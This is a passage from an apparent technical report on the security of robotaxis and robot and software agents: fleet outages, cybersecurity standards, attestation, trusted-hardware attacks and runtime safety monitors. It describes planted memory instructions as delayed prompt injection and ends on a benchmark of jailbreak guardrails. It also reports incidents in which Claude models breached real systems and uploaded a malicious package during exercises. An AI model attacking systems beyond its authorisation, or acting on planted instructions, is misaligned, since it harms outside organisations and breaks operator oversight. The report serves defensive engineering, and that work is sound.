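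Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline and the remote assistants were both overloaded during the same emergency, so neither could serve as a backup for the other.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cars that someone had to retrieve by hand. This fits Waymo's figure of 4% of 1,593 stops, or about 64. That is a small share of the stops, but a single car was enough to delay the ambulance.

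No attacker was involved in the jam, but one who could make hundreds of cars uncertain at once might cause a similar one. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as having a blackout so that cars there ask less often. This marker also needs protection, because a false one could make cars less cautious at junctions where the lights still work.

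### Robotaxi outages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the Chinese city of Wuhan. Reuters (2026) reports that at least 100 vehicles were affected and that police blamed a "system failure", with the cause still under investigation the next day. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for hours. No injuries were reported, although videos appeared to show other drivers hitting stopped cars from behind. "System failure" could mean a fault in the cars, the network or a central server. But the fact that so many cars stopped together suggests that they shared a dependency, which an attacker would look for.

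Waymo had two setbacks in November 2026, neither of them a cyberattack. It paused its San Francisco service when cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles also banned its cars from freeways because they had driven into construction zones, which the department called "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Road layouts can change overnight, so a map or model that was safe may become unsafe within days.

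### Rating a threat with ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is the main international standard for cybersecurity in road vehicles. A team using its method, threat analysis and risk assessment, first identifies what needs protection and what could happen to it. The team rates the harm to road users as negligible, moderate, major or severe in terms of safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy. It then works out how an attack could happen and rates how feasible it is. The team combines the two ratings into a risk value from 1 (lowest) to 5 and decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

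Suppose an attacker takes over a remote worker's account and falsely tells a car that a stopped school bus has no active signals. A child could die, so the safety impact is severe. One way to rate the attack's feasibility is to add up points for five kinds of difficulty, with more points meaning a harder attack. The judgements in the table are invented and use the example scale in the standard's annex, which companies may replace with their own.

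| Difficulty | Password only | Physical login device and company-managed computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a week: 1 | Up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Opportunity | Easy: 1 | Moderate: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 8 | 21 |
| Feasibility | High (0–13 points) | Low (20–24 points) |
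| Risk, with severe impact | 5 | 3 |

The better login reduces the risk from 5 to 3, but no further, because the possible harm is the same. The company may want another protection, such as asking a second worker about school buses.

The result depends heavily on the team's judgement. If the team thought that the attack on the better login would take up to six months instead of one, that entry would rise from 4 points to 17 and the risk would fall to 2. The annex describes harm to an individual road user or vehicle, so one stalled taxi and 800 stalled taxis could get the same rating. A robotaxi company should therefore rate the loss of the whole fleet as a separate threat.

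Tesla says in its letter that its security framework is certified to ISO 21434. The certification concerns the company's process and not the security of a particular car, much as compliance with the medical software standard IEC 81001-5-1 concerns process.

### UN, US and Chinese rules

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for selling a new type of vehicle. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the system it uses to manage cyber risks. It must also show that it has assessed and reduced the risks to each vehicle type, including attacks through the manufacturer's servers. After the sale, it must keep watching for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. Manufacturers commonly use ISO/SAE 21434 to organise this work, but the regulation doesn't require it.

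UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle type uses, and check whether an update affects anything the authorities have approved. A new AI driving model could therefore need fresh approval even if the car looks the same. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous version or enter a safe state.

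Both regulations apply in countries that have adopted them under a 1958 UN agreement, including EU members and Japan. In the EU, they have covered new vehicle types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024. They apply to cars, vans, lorries and buses, but would usually not cover a delivery robot that travels on pavements, even if it ran the same AI model as a van.

The United States isn't part of the 1958 agreement. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which don't cover cybersecurity. The federal road safety agency publishes voluntary cybersecurity advice and can require a recall if a flaw makes a vehicle unsafe. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, which is how California could ban Waymo from freeways.

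A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 bans certain connection and automated driving software with links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The ban extends to connection hardware with such links from model year 2030. Waymo supports the rule in its letter. The rule addresses the danger of a hostile supplier, but it would still allow American software with a weak login.

China has two mandatory standards, GB 44495 for cybersecurity and GB 44496 for software updates, that cover mostly the same subjects as the UN regulations. They have applied to new vehicle types since January 2026, and from January 2028 they will also apply to types that were already approved. GB 44495 specifies more detailed technical tests than Regulation 155. It also forbids vehicles to send data directly abroad, so a robotaxi in China presumably couldn't use remote staff in another country as Waymo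 does. A company that moves one driving system between these markets may have to change its servers and staffing as well as its paperwork.

### The minimum for public roads

Evidence for the technical protections comes mostly from experiments, while the San Francisco power cut is evidence for those that apply to whole fleets. The operator should run the tests on a closed track or in simulation.

| Protection | Evidence for it | Test |
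|---|---|---|
| Cross-checks between lidar, cameras, radar, satellite positions and motion sensors | The 60 km/h lidar attack; the satellite attack on Apollo's positioning software | Feed in false lidar and satellite data, and confirm that the car still reaches a safe state |
| A barrier between internet-connected parts and the driving controls | The Jeep attack on a real road | Try to send a braking command from the entertainment system |
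| A check of which vehicles each account may control | The flaws in Kia's website | Use one account to request control of another vehicle |
| Physical login devices for remote staff, with limits on their commands inside the vehicle | Company letters, without published attack tests; the Austin school bus shows the harm a wrong answer can do | Send false answers and unsafe paths from a test account, and record which ones the car follows |
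| A way for the whole fleet to clear the road without remote help | Blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco; the Wuhan outage | Cut off all remote staff at once while the traffic lights are dark |
| Early warning of a surge in requests, and a separate, staffed line for emergency services | The backlog from 5 p.m. and the 53-minute call | Hold a joint exercise with the city and time how long callers wait |
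| A quick way for emergency crews to move a stopped car, which a thief can't easily use | San Francisco crews had to move cars themselves | Time a fire crew, then have testers try the same thing without permission |

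## Moving an agent to a new host

A robotaxi's software usually runs on the same computer all day, and its operator can inspect that computer at the depot. When an agent's running software moves to a new host, that computer may belong to someone else. The host's owner then needs to know whether to trust the agent, and the agent's owner needs to know whether to trust the host.

Protecting a host from an agent is easier than protecting an agent from its host, because the host's operator can restrict the agent to a few files and network addresses, watch what it does and shut it down. The agent's owner has no such control over the host.

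### The malicious-host problem

Researchers studied both questions in the 1990s, when they expected small programs to travel around the internet comparing prices and booking flights. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) reviewed this work for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because computing had become much more complex, but the central problem is the same.

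A host has to read an agent's code to run it, so it can copy or change anything the agent carries unencrypted, feed the agent false information, delay it or delete it. Jansen and Karygiannis conclude that an agent can't prevent this, although its owner may be able to detect it afterwards.

Tampering gets harder to detect with every extra host. The owner's signature protects the agent's original code and data, but it doesn't cover anything the agent picks up on the way. If the second host gives the agent a false price, the owner's signature will still be valid at the third host, so checking it won't reveal the false price.

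Jansen and Karygiannis describe several partial remedies:

- Each host signs an entry naming itself and the next host, so a later host can refuse an agent that has been somewhere suspicious.
- The agent seals each result with a secret key and destroys the key before leaving. A later host then can't alter earlier results, unless a dishonest host kept a copy of the key and the agent comes back.
- The owner sends several copies through different hosts and compares their answers. This is cheap for a price search but expensive for a large AI model.

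A simple and useful precaution is to keep the sensitive part of the work on a computer the owner controls. A travelling agent can look for the best price while a second agent, on the owner's computer, signs for the purchase. Similarly, a robot's agent could plan a delivery on a borrowed computer while the hospital's server decides whether to unlock the medicine cupboard.

### Computing with an encrypted function

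Sander and Tschudin proposed a way for the host to run a function without learning what it is. The agent's owner encrypts the function f and sends the host a program that computes the encrypted version. The host runs the program on its own input x and returns an encrypted answer, which the owner decrypts to get f(x).

Suppose the owner's secret pricing rule is f(x) = 3x + 5. The owner encrypts the 3 and the 5 using a scheme in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum. A host with x = 4 then calculates

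E(3)⁴ × E(5) = E(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 5) = E(17)

The owner decrypts this to 17, and the host never has access to the 3 or the 5. Later schemes can in principle handle any calculation, but they are far too slow for a robot model that has billions of parameters and must produce motor commands several times a second.

Encryption also leaves the host many ways to cheat. It can refuse to run the program, supply a false x or replay an old answer. If it can learn the decrypted answers, it can work out the function by trying different inputs. In this example, f(0) = 5 and f(1) = 8 would be enough. An agent could carry a signing key hidden inside an encrypted function, but even a host that couldn't copy the key might be able to sign documents of its choice with it.

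A robot's motors need unencrypted commands, so something on the robot has to decrypt the agent's encrypted answer, and a malicious host can change it at that point. Robot owners therefore mostly have to establish that a host is trustworthy before sending it anything valuable.

### The move, step by step

Suppose a hospital's linen robot breaks down halfway through a delivery, and staff move its agent to a spare robot. The hospital's server, which manages the move, first pauses the old copy so that the agent's memory doesn't change during the transfer and two robots don't act on the same job.

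| Step | What happens | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the agent and host | Each proves its identity with a key, and the server checks both against its list | A stranger's machine poses as the spare robot, or a hostile program poses as the linen agent |
| 2. Check signed files | The spare robot checks the signature and version of the software, the model and every small tuning file | Someone has altered a file, or it is out of date |
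| 3. Obtain attestation | The spare robot's security chip reports which software the robot has started | The server sends secrets to a genuine robot with infected software |
| 4. Issue local credentials | The server creates new credentials for this robot at this site | One stolen credential works on many machines, as with the Shark vacuums |
| 5. Transfer only necessary memory | The server sends the unfinished job and little else | Private data or planted instructions travel with the agent |
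| 6. Test | The agent drives slowly in an empty area, with no real jobs | A perfect copy misjudges the new body, perhaps because the camera is higher |
| 7. Activate | The server assigns the job to the spare robot only | Both robots try to deliver the linen, or neither does |
| 8. Revoke the old copy | The server cancels the old robot's credentials and erases its job | Someone repairs or steals the old robot, and it carries on with valid permissions |

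Attestation has to come before the server sends the credentials and memory, because the server can't take a secret back. Revocation comes last so that the hospital can return to the old copy if the test fails. But if staff are moving the agent because they suspect an attack on the old robot, they should revoke its credentials first and accept the delay, since a compromised robot may ignore an order to pause.

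Jansen and Karygiannis point out that a signature can show who produced some code but doesn't guarantee that the code works properly.

The eighth step also has a limit. The server can cancel a credential, but nobody can prove that the old host, or someone who intercepted the transfer, hasn't kept a copy of the agent. Jansen and Karygiannis describe an attacker who captures an agent's "buy order" and sends it again. If every job has a number that the server accepts only once, a saved copy can't repeat the job.

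### How attestation works

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), published by the internet standards body IETF, provides the standard terms. The "attester" is the machine being examined, here the spare robot. The "verifier" judges the attester's evidence and might be a service run by the robot's maker. The "relying party" uses the verdict, and here it is the hospital's server.

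The evidence builds up while the robot starts. Before each program runs, the one before it calculates the new program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. It then adds the fingerprint to a register in the security chip, which is often a type called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM):

new register value = H(old register value ‖ fingerprint)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two values together. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own start. When the server wants to check the robot, six messages or actions follow:

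1. The server sends the robot a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The chip signs the register value and the nonce with a key that never leaves the chip. The robot returns this signed report with a list of the programs it has started.
3. The server forwards the report and the list to the verifier.
4. The verifier checks that the key belongs to a genuine chip, the signature is valid and the nonce is the right one. It also checks that the list reproduces the register value and contains only approved programs.
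5. The verifier sends the server a signed result.
6. The server encrypts the new credentials so that only a key named in the report can open them, and sends them to the robot.

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, an attacker could record a good report on Monday, infect the robot on Tuesday and send Monday's report whenever the server asked for one. The verifier rejects the old report because it contains Monday's nonce.

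An infected robot could also pass the server's challenge to a healthy robot and return the healthy robot's answer. The encryption in the last step protects the credentials from this attack by locking them to a key in the healthy robot, so the infected one can't open them.

IETF's *RATS Arch & Terms* (2021), an earlier draft, calls this kind of arrangement the "background-check model". In the alternative "passport model", the robot gets a signed result in advance and shows it at each site. This is convenient where the network is poor, but the result may be hours old.

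*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the value of an attestation depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved software, and the hardware maker's honesty and security. Start-up attestation also provides little evidence about what happens later, because the record of how the robot started stays the same even if an attacker takes over a program while it is running.

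Common attestation formats are still being developed. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) lists a 2025 proposed standard for the token that carries claims about a device, but two formats for the verifier's results were still drafts in May 2026. A hospital with robots from several makers may therefore need several verifiers.

### A ROS 2 test with one robot

Gonzales, Liesdyanto and colleagues at Texas A&M tested attestation on real hardware in *Practical Zero-Trust for Mission-Critical Robotic Fleets via Hardware Attestation* (September 2026). They used one small wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, rather than a fleet. It ran ROS 2 on a Raspberry Pi computer and received 50 speed commands a second over Wi-Fi. A TPM checked the robot's identity and software before it joined the network, which added 314 milliseconds to its start-up.

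That delay is negligible for a robot that starts once a shift, but it is the paper's only attestation result. Gonzales and colleagues don't report trying to join with a cloned robot or altered software, so the study shows that attestation is fast enough on a cheap robot but not whether it resists attack.

The rest of the experiment shows why a check at start-up isn't enough. The team attacked the robot after it had joined:

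| Attack | Effect on the robot | What detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged messages that disconnect Wi-Fi devices | Lost contact and left its path | A separate radio monitor |
| Flood of network test messages | Late steering and wide turns | A traffic threshold |
| Flood of requests for a remote login | Repeated complete stops | A connection threshold |
| Altered speed commands from a computer in the middle | Received false speeds | A timing pattern, and a check of network addresses |

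The last attack barely changed the usual measures of network quality. To detect it, the controller added a small random delay to each command, drawn from a normal distribution. The robot then calculated the kurtosis of the delays, a measure of how much they are dominated by extreme values:

K = average of (delay − mean)⁴ / (average of (delay − mean)²)²

The kurtosis, K, is 3 for a normal distribution. The attacker's computer disturbed the timing of the commands as it intercepted and rewrote them, which pushed K below 2.0 or above 4.5. The detector caught all 20 attacks and raised one false alarm in 20 runs without an attack.

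These are good results for a method that adds nothing to the messages, but 20 runs is a small number. A detector that caught only 86% of attacks on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching 20 in a row. If the rate of one false alarm in 20 held for every five-second window, a robot would give 36 false alarms an hour. In the published settings, commands leave every 20 milliseconds and the random delays have a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, so about 16% of the gaps should come out negative, which is impossible. The paper doesn't explain how the controller dealt with this.

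The detector also needs five seconds of data. A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second would travel 7.5 metres in that time, so the method is better suited to finding an intruder than to preventing a collision. Authenticating the speed commands with SROS2 would have blocked the alteration. Gonzales and colleagues avoided SROS2 because they consider its overhead too high for small computers, but they didn't measure it.

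### Protected processor areas

Many recent processors offer protection against a malicious host that is more practical than encrypted functions. They can run an agent in a protected area, usually called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator isn't supposed to be able to read. The processor encrypts the area's memory and blocks the operating system from accessing it. The area can also produce an attestation report, which the agent's owner can use to check the code inside before sending a model or a password. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are the main versions for servers.

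In 2025, researchers broke these protections with cheap equipment. They placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. According to Intel (2025), one attack, WireTap, only read the encrypted memory, while another, Battering RAM, could also rewrite what SGX was protecting. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, says the board cost less than 50 euros and the attack also worked on AMD servers.

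The third attack did the most damage to attestation. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for attacking newer DDR5 memory. A hobbyist could build it for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated that such a setup would cost around $170,000. The attack works because these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory location the same way. By watching for repeated patterns, the team recovered an attestation key from an Intel machine that had passed Intel's checks as fully up to date.

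With that key, the team could sign reports for software that had no protection. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. In the hospital's exchange, the verifier would have received a genuine signature, the right nonce and approved fingerprints, so the server would have sent its secrets to the attacker.

Attacking a trusted execution environment through the memory bus requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and the owner of a malicious host has both. Intel and AMD exclude such attacks from those they promise their products will resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) applies that exclusion to the newest attack, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel can't repair existing processors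 with an update.

The remaining defence is to know where the machine is. An agent's owner can accept only reports from particular processors in guarded buildings. This works reasonably well for a large cloud provider, although KU Leuven points out that data centre maintenance staff would have the necessary access. It works badly for a server in an unlocked warehouse cupboard or a robot that is kept overnight in a shared depot. The experiments tested server processors, so they don't show how well the chips in most robots would resist the same attacks, but a robot's owner shouldn't assume they would do better.

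### What to do with the agent's memory

An agent's memory can be dangerous even when the new host is trustworthy. It may contain information that people at the new site have no right to see, or instructions that an attacker planted at the old one. The safest rule is to transfer only what the job needs.

| What the linen robot remembers | Send it to the spare robot? |
|---|---|
| The current job, load and destination | Yes, after checking that they make sense |
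| The map of the hospital | No, load the current signed map from the server |
| Camera images of wards and patients | No |
| Passwords and keys | No, issue new ones |
| Its own notes, such as "lift B often sticks" | Only after review, with a record of where each came from |

Planted instructions are a delayed form of prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum warns that injected text can stay in memory and resurface in later decisions, and that an agent can keep acting on a false premise long after its source is gone. The Forum gives no figures for how often this happens. Moving the agent to a new host can make the same text much more harmful. Suppose a stranger's email leads a cloud agent to save the note "always copy reports to this address". The note does little harm while the agent writes restaurant reviews, but it causes a serious leak once the agent moves to a clinic and starts summarising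 patient records.

Signing the memory doesn't solve this, because the note was already there when the old host signed. A 1990s technique called "state appraisal" is more useful. The agent's author and owner write checks that travel with the agent, and the new host runs them before deciding what the agent may do. For the linen robot, the checks might confirm that the destination is on the map, the load is within the new robot's limit and the job is less than an hour old. An agent that fails could get restricted permissions, or none.

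These checks work for numbers and places, though Jansen and Karygiannis doubted that they would catch subtle changes. Sentences are much harder to check. "Ward 6 prefers deliveries through the side door" could be a helpful tip or an attacker's attempt to get a door opened. A person can review a few such notes but not thousands, which is another reason to transfer very little.

### How long a credential should last

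The new host's credentials need an expiry time. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* recommends making them narrow, short-lived and easy to remove, but it gives no specific lifetimes. The right lifetime depends on the network as well as the risk of theft.

Suppose the spare robot renews its credential every five minutes while it has a connection. If the network fails just before a renewal, the credential has already used up five minutes. The robot can therefore count on

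time offline = lifetime − renewal interval

A thief who copies the credential immediately after a renewal can use it for the whole lifetime.

| Lifetime | Guaranteed time offline | Longest use by a thief |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 40 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 8 hours | 7 hours 55 minutes | 8 hours |

If the hospital's network fails for 30 minutes, the 15-minute credential expires 15 to 20 minutes before the connection returns, and the robot may be stuck outside a locked door with the linen. The 45-minute and eight-hour credentials both stay valid, but a thief could use the eight-hour one for most of a working day. A hospital whose network failures rarely last more than 40 minutes should probably choose 45 minutes. If the robot renewed its credential more often, a slightly shorter lifetime would cover the same time offline.

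The calculation assumes that the thief can't renew the credential. The server should therefore require the robot's security chip to sign every renewal request. Ideally, doors and lifts should also require a signature from the chip each time, so that a copied credential is useless on another machine. These signatures don't help if the attacker controls the robot itself, so the server also needs a way to refuse renewals.

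An administrator can revoke a credential early, but a door that has lost its network connection won't receive the revocation. The credential will still expire there, provided the door's clock is right. Short lifetimes are therefore most useful during network failures, although that is also when they cause the most trouble.

An expired credential also shouldn't make the robot stop wherever it is. NVIDIA recommends switching to a safer state that the operator approved in advance. For a physical machine, this may mean continuing to operate in a controlled way. The hospital has to decide which actions the robot may still take without a connection, such as clearing a corridor.

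### Agents that move between cloud, desktop and local systems

Software-only agents can change hosts several times in one task. The office agent, for example, moves from the cloud to a clinic's computer and then to a doctor's tablet. The cloud provider probably isolates each customer's agent, but on a desktop the agent may run beside the user's files and saved logins.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined four popular agents that run on users' own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four put trusted instructions and untrusted data into the same context, the text that the model reads before choosing its next action. They also enforced their file restrictions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming messages, so an attacker who took over that code might get past the restrictions. OpenClaw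 alone had accumulated more than 100 listed security flaws between its release in November 2025 and the study in May 2026. Pirch and colleagues argue that well-known operating-system techniques, such as separating privileges, would fix many of these weaknesses.

Moving an agent can also give it a dangerous combination of abilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A cloud agent that reads websites and sends email already has the last two, and it gains the first when it moves to the clinic's computer and can read patient records. The clinic could block the agent's email or web access while it handles the records, but this would make the agent less useful.

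Identity is harder to manage for an agent than for a person. The Forum notes that common login systems such as OAuth 2.0 assume predictable software and one authenticated person or machine. An agent's action involves a user, a program, a model and a host. Moving the agent changes at least one of these, but the name on the credential may stay the same. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present a valid identity while running a compromised model on a tampered machine.

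Several recent designs tie an agent's identity to more of these parts. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares an agent's model, tools and standing instructions with the approved versions just before the agent runs, and blocks the agent if any of them differ. That should catch a host that swaps in a cheaper or poisoned model. The design exists only as a simulation, which runs the checks inside the same process and doesn't examine the host. It also doesn't recheck agents in other organisations that a request reaches later, so the problem of the third host, which Jansen and Karygiannis described in 1999, remains.

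*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that covers the result as well. The user sends a request with a policy and a nonce, and gets back a signed report on the model, input, policy and answer. The user can use this report to check which model produced the answer. For agents that move between cloud companies, *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, which lets protected areas on Intel and AMD processors verify each other. Both systems depend on the kind of hardware that the interposer attacks defeated.

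None of these checks would detect an approved agent acting on a planted note. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for supercomputers that addresses this by checking whether an agent's actions fit the job its user authorised. A clinic could use the same idea to flag an agent that was meant to book appointments but was reading test results. It is difficult, though, to write rules that allow for every legitimate way of doing a job.

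### When the agent has wrong information about its setting

After a move, the agent needs an accurate description of where it is, and a false one can be as harmful as a false credential. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. They were also running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

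In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. The model kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that they were real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

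Correcting the description therefore helps, but not reliably enough to be the only protection. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated. During the test step of a move, staff should block the real network and issue credentials that grant no access, whatever they tell the model. They also need to replace the test description before activation, because an agent still instructed that "all people in this area are dummies" could be dangerous on a ward, even with the right software, a healthy host and valid credentials.

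## Limiting harm while the agent runs

An agent can pass every check during a move and still act on a mistaken view of its surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that testing can't anticipate every such mistake. Some protections therefore have to limit what the model's commands can do, even when the model is wrong or an attacker controls it.

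| Protection | Where it sits | What it limits | What would disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | On the servers, doors and lifts that the agent uses | Jobs, tools, data and rooms | A stolen credential with wider permissions, or control of the server |
| Bounds on speed, force and area | In the motor drives or the safety controller | How hard the machine can hit something, and where | Changed settings, a false position, or a heavier load than the bounds assume |
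| Independent safety controller | On its own computer, with its own sensors and a direct connection to motor power | Movement near people and obstacles | A default password, a covered scanner, or a hazard its sensors can't detect |
| Action check | Between the model and the motors | Individual commands | Control of the computer it runs on, false sensor data, or another route to the motors |
| Human takeover | With someone who has a stop button or manual controls | Anything the person notices in time | A lost link, too many alarms, or nobody nearby |

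An attacker with administrator rights can turn off an action check that runs on the same computer as the AI agent. On an open ROS 2 network, an attacker could also bypass the check by publishing speed commands directly to the wheel driver. The safety controller should therefore be the last component every command passes through before reaching the motors, and the AI agent should not be able to loosen the controller's limits.

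Permissions work best when something other than the agent enforces them. A robot that delivers hospital linen needs to open service doors and call lifts, but never to open the medicine cupboard, so the cupboard's lock should reject the robot's credential whatever its model outputs.

Permissions also help guard against attacks that break no safety rule. For example, a hijacked robot could carry stolen medicine out of a hospital without exceeding any speed limit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes an authorisation check against this kind of hijacking. The check rejected every unauthorised action in live tests with language models, but the tests were preliminary and involved no robot or simulator.

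Speed limits are effective because a machine's kinetic energy is ½mv², so halving its speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A 100 kg robot has about 113 joules at 1.5 m/s and 28 joules at 0.75 m/s. For robots that work beside people, Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, which lists limits for the force, pressure and energy of contact with the human body. The risk of injury also depends on the tool, because a force that is harmless with a padded gripper could cause a serious injury if the gripper is holding a knife.

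### A simple controller in reserve

Cutting the power isn't always safe; a walking humanoid, for example, would fall over. The Simplex architecture gives the machine a trusted controller to fall back on. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller runs. *GURU* (2026) credits the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and lists later uses in aircraft and spacecraft.

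In a hospital corridor, it might work like this:

1. The AI model proposes a speed and direction.
2. The monitor calculates where that would put the robot a moment later.
3. If the simple controller could still reach a safe state from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If not, the simple controller takes over immediately and brakes or steers clear.
5. The AI model regains control only once the robot is well away from the limit, so that control doesn't flicker back and forth.

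The monitor has to switch to the simple controller before the robot reaches the limit, while recovery is still possible. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that how much the AI model can be allowed to do therefore depends on how large a region engineers can show the simple controller can recover from. If the estimate is too cautious, the simple controller will keep interrupting useful work. Their design for mobile robots recalculates the region for current conditions and switches between several trusted controllers. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

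Simplex is attractive for portable agents because its safety argument depends on the monitor and the simple controller. In principle, a company could install a new AI model without redoing that argument. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that this holds only under certain conditions, which a widely used way of certifying such systems violates.

The arrangement depends on four assumptions:

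- The sensors show where the machine and the obstacles really are.
- The monitor and the simple controller react before the machine leaves the region from which it can recover.
- The machine can always reach a safe state from inside that region.
- An attacker can't change the monitor or the simple controller, or send commands around them.

Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues (2026), in *Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture*, tested a closely related design on real robots. An AI model chose short moves, such as walking forward 75 cm. Separate planning software then looked for a safe way to make each move, and accepted only motions that satisfied

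next clearance ≥ 0.95 × current clearance

at every step of 0.05 seconds. Clearance is the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle. With a gap of 1 metre, the robot may close 5 cm in one step, which is a speed of 1 m/s. With a gap of 20 cm, it may close only 1 cm, or 0.2 m/s, so it has to slow down as it approaches. If no motion passes, the robot stands still.

In the largest test, a Unitree G1 humanoid collided in all 60 runs without this layer and in none of 60 with it. This comparison overstates the layer's benefit, because switching it off also removed the robot's ordinary obstacle avoidance. In a fairer test, the ordinary planning software kept running and an obstacle was suddenly placed in the robot's way. The G1 collided in all 20 runs without the clearance rule and in none of 20 with it, and it reached its target more often with the rule (70% against 55%). The 60 collision-free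 runs in the largest test are still consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 5%.

The same design worked less well on a Vision 60 robot dog, where the assumption about sensors did not hold. The collision rate on complex tasks fell from 91% to 8%, and the remaining collisions happened mainly because the robot's older lidar missed obstacles such as thin wires, table edges and narrow poles. Nobody attacked either robot, but an attacker who hid an obstacle from the lidar would exploit the same weakness. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the robot can stop instantly, which no real machine can do.

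### Stopping distance and checks in the cloud

The distance a machine travels after a hazard appears is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake and a is its braking deceleration. The first part is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking.

| Machine | Speed | Braking | Distance with a 0.2 s delay | Distance with a 1.0 s delay |
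|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor robot | 1.5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 0.3 + 1.125 ≈ 1.4 m | 1.5 + 1.125 ≈ 2.6 m |
| Car | 15 m/s | 6 m/s² | 3 + 18.75 ≈ 21.8 m | 15 + 18.75 ≈ 33.8 m |

The extra 0.8 seconds of delay adds 1.2 metres to the robot's stopping distance and 12 metres to the car's. With a one-second delay, the robot would have to slow to just under 1 m/s to stop within its original 1.4 metres. Weaker braking also increases stopping distance. If a heavy load halved the robot's deceleration, the robot would need about 2.6 metres to stop, even with the short delay.

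Running a check in the cloud adds a delay, made up of the message's travel time there and back, the server's computing time and any wait in a queue. If messages took 150 milliseconds each way, like those between Waymo's cars and its US staff, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s would travel 4.5 metres during the round trip alone. If the link failed, the answer might never arrive. Emergency braking and force limits therefore have to run on the machine.

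The cloud is still useful for slower decisions, such as whether a job is authorised or whether a route crosses a closed ward. An operator can require cloud approval before a machine starts a job, but the machine should never need approval to stop.

Even local checks can be slow. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes an obstacle filter that took 49.3 milliseconds per step in simulated tasks, barely within the 50 milliseconds available at 20 commands a second. The safety calculation took only about 11 milliseconds, and finding and identifying objects took most of the rest. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor needs to diagnose a problem can cause the collision it was supposed to prevent.

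People are even slower. If a remote worker took two seconds to notice a hazard and react, a car at 15 m/s would travel 30 metres before it began to brake. Human takeover is better suited to after the machine has slowed down or stopped.

### How well action monitors work

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested six monitors in a household simulator, with 300 dangerous instructions and 300 safe ones. Five jailbreak methods disguised or reworded the dangerous instructions. The table shows results for four of the monitors, with GPT-4o as the agent's planner. In these results, Llama Guard and EMBGuard read only text.

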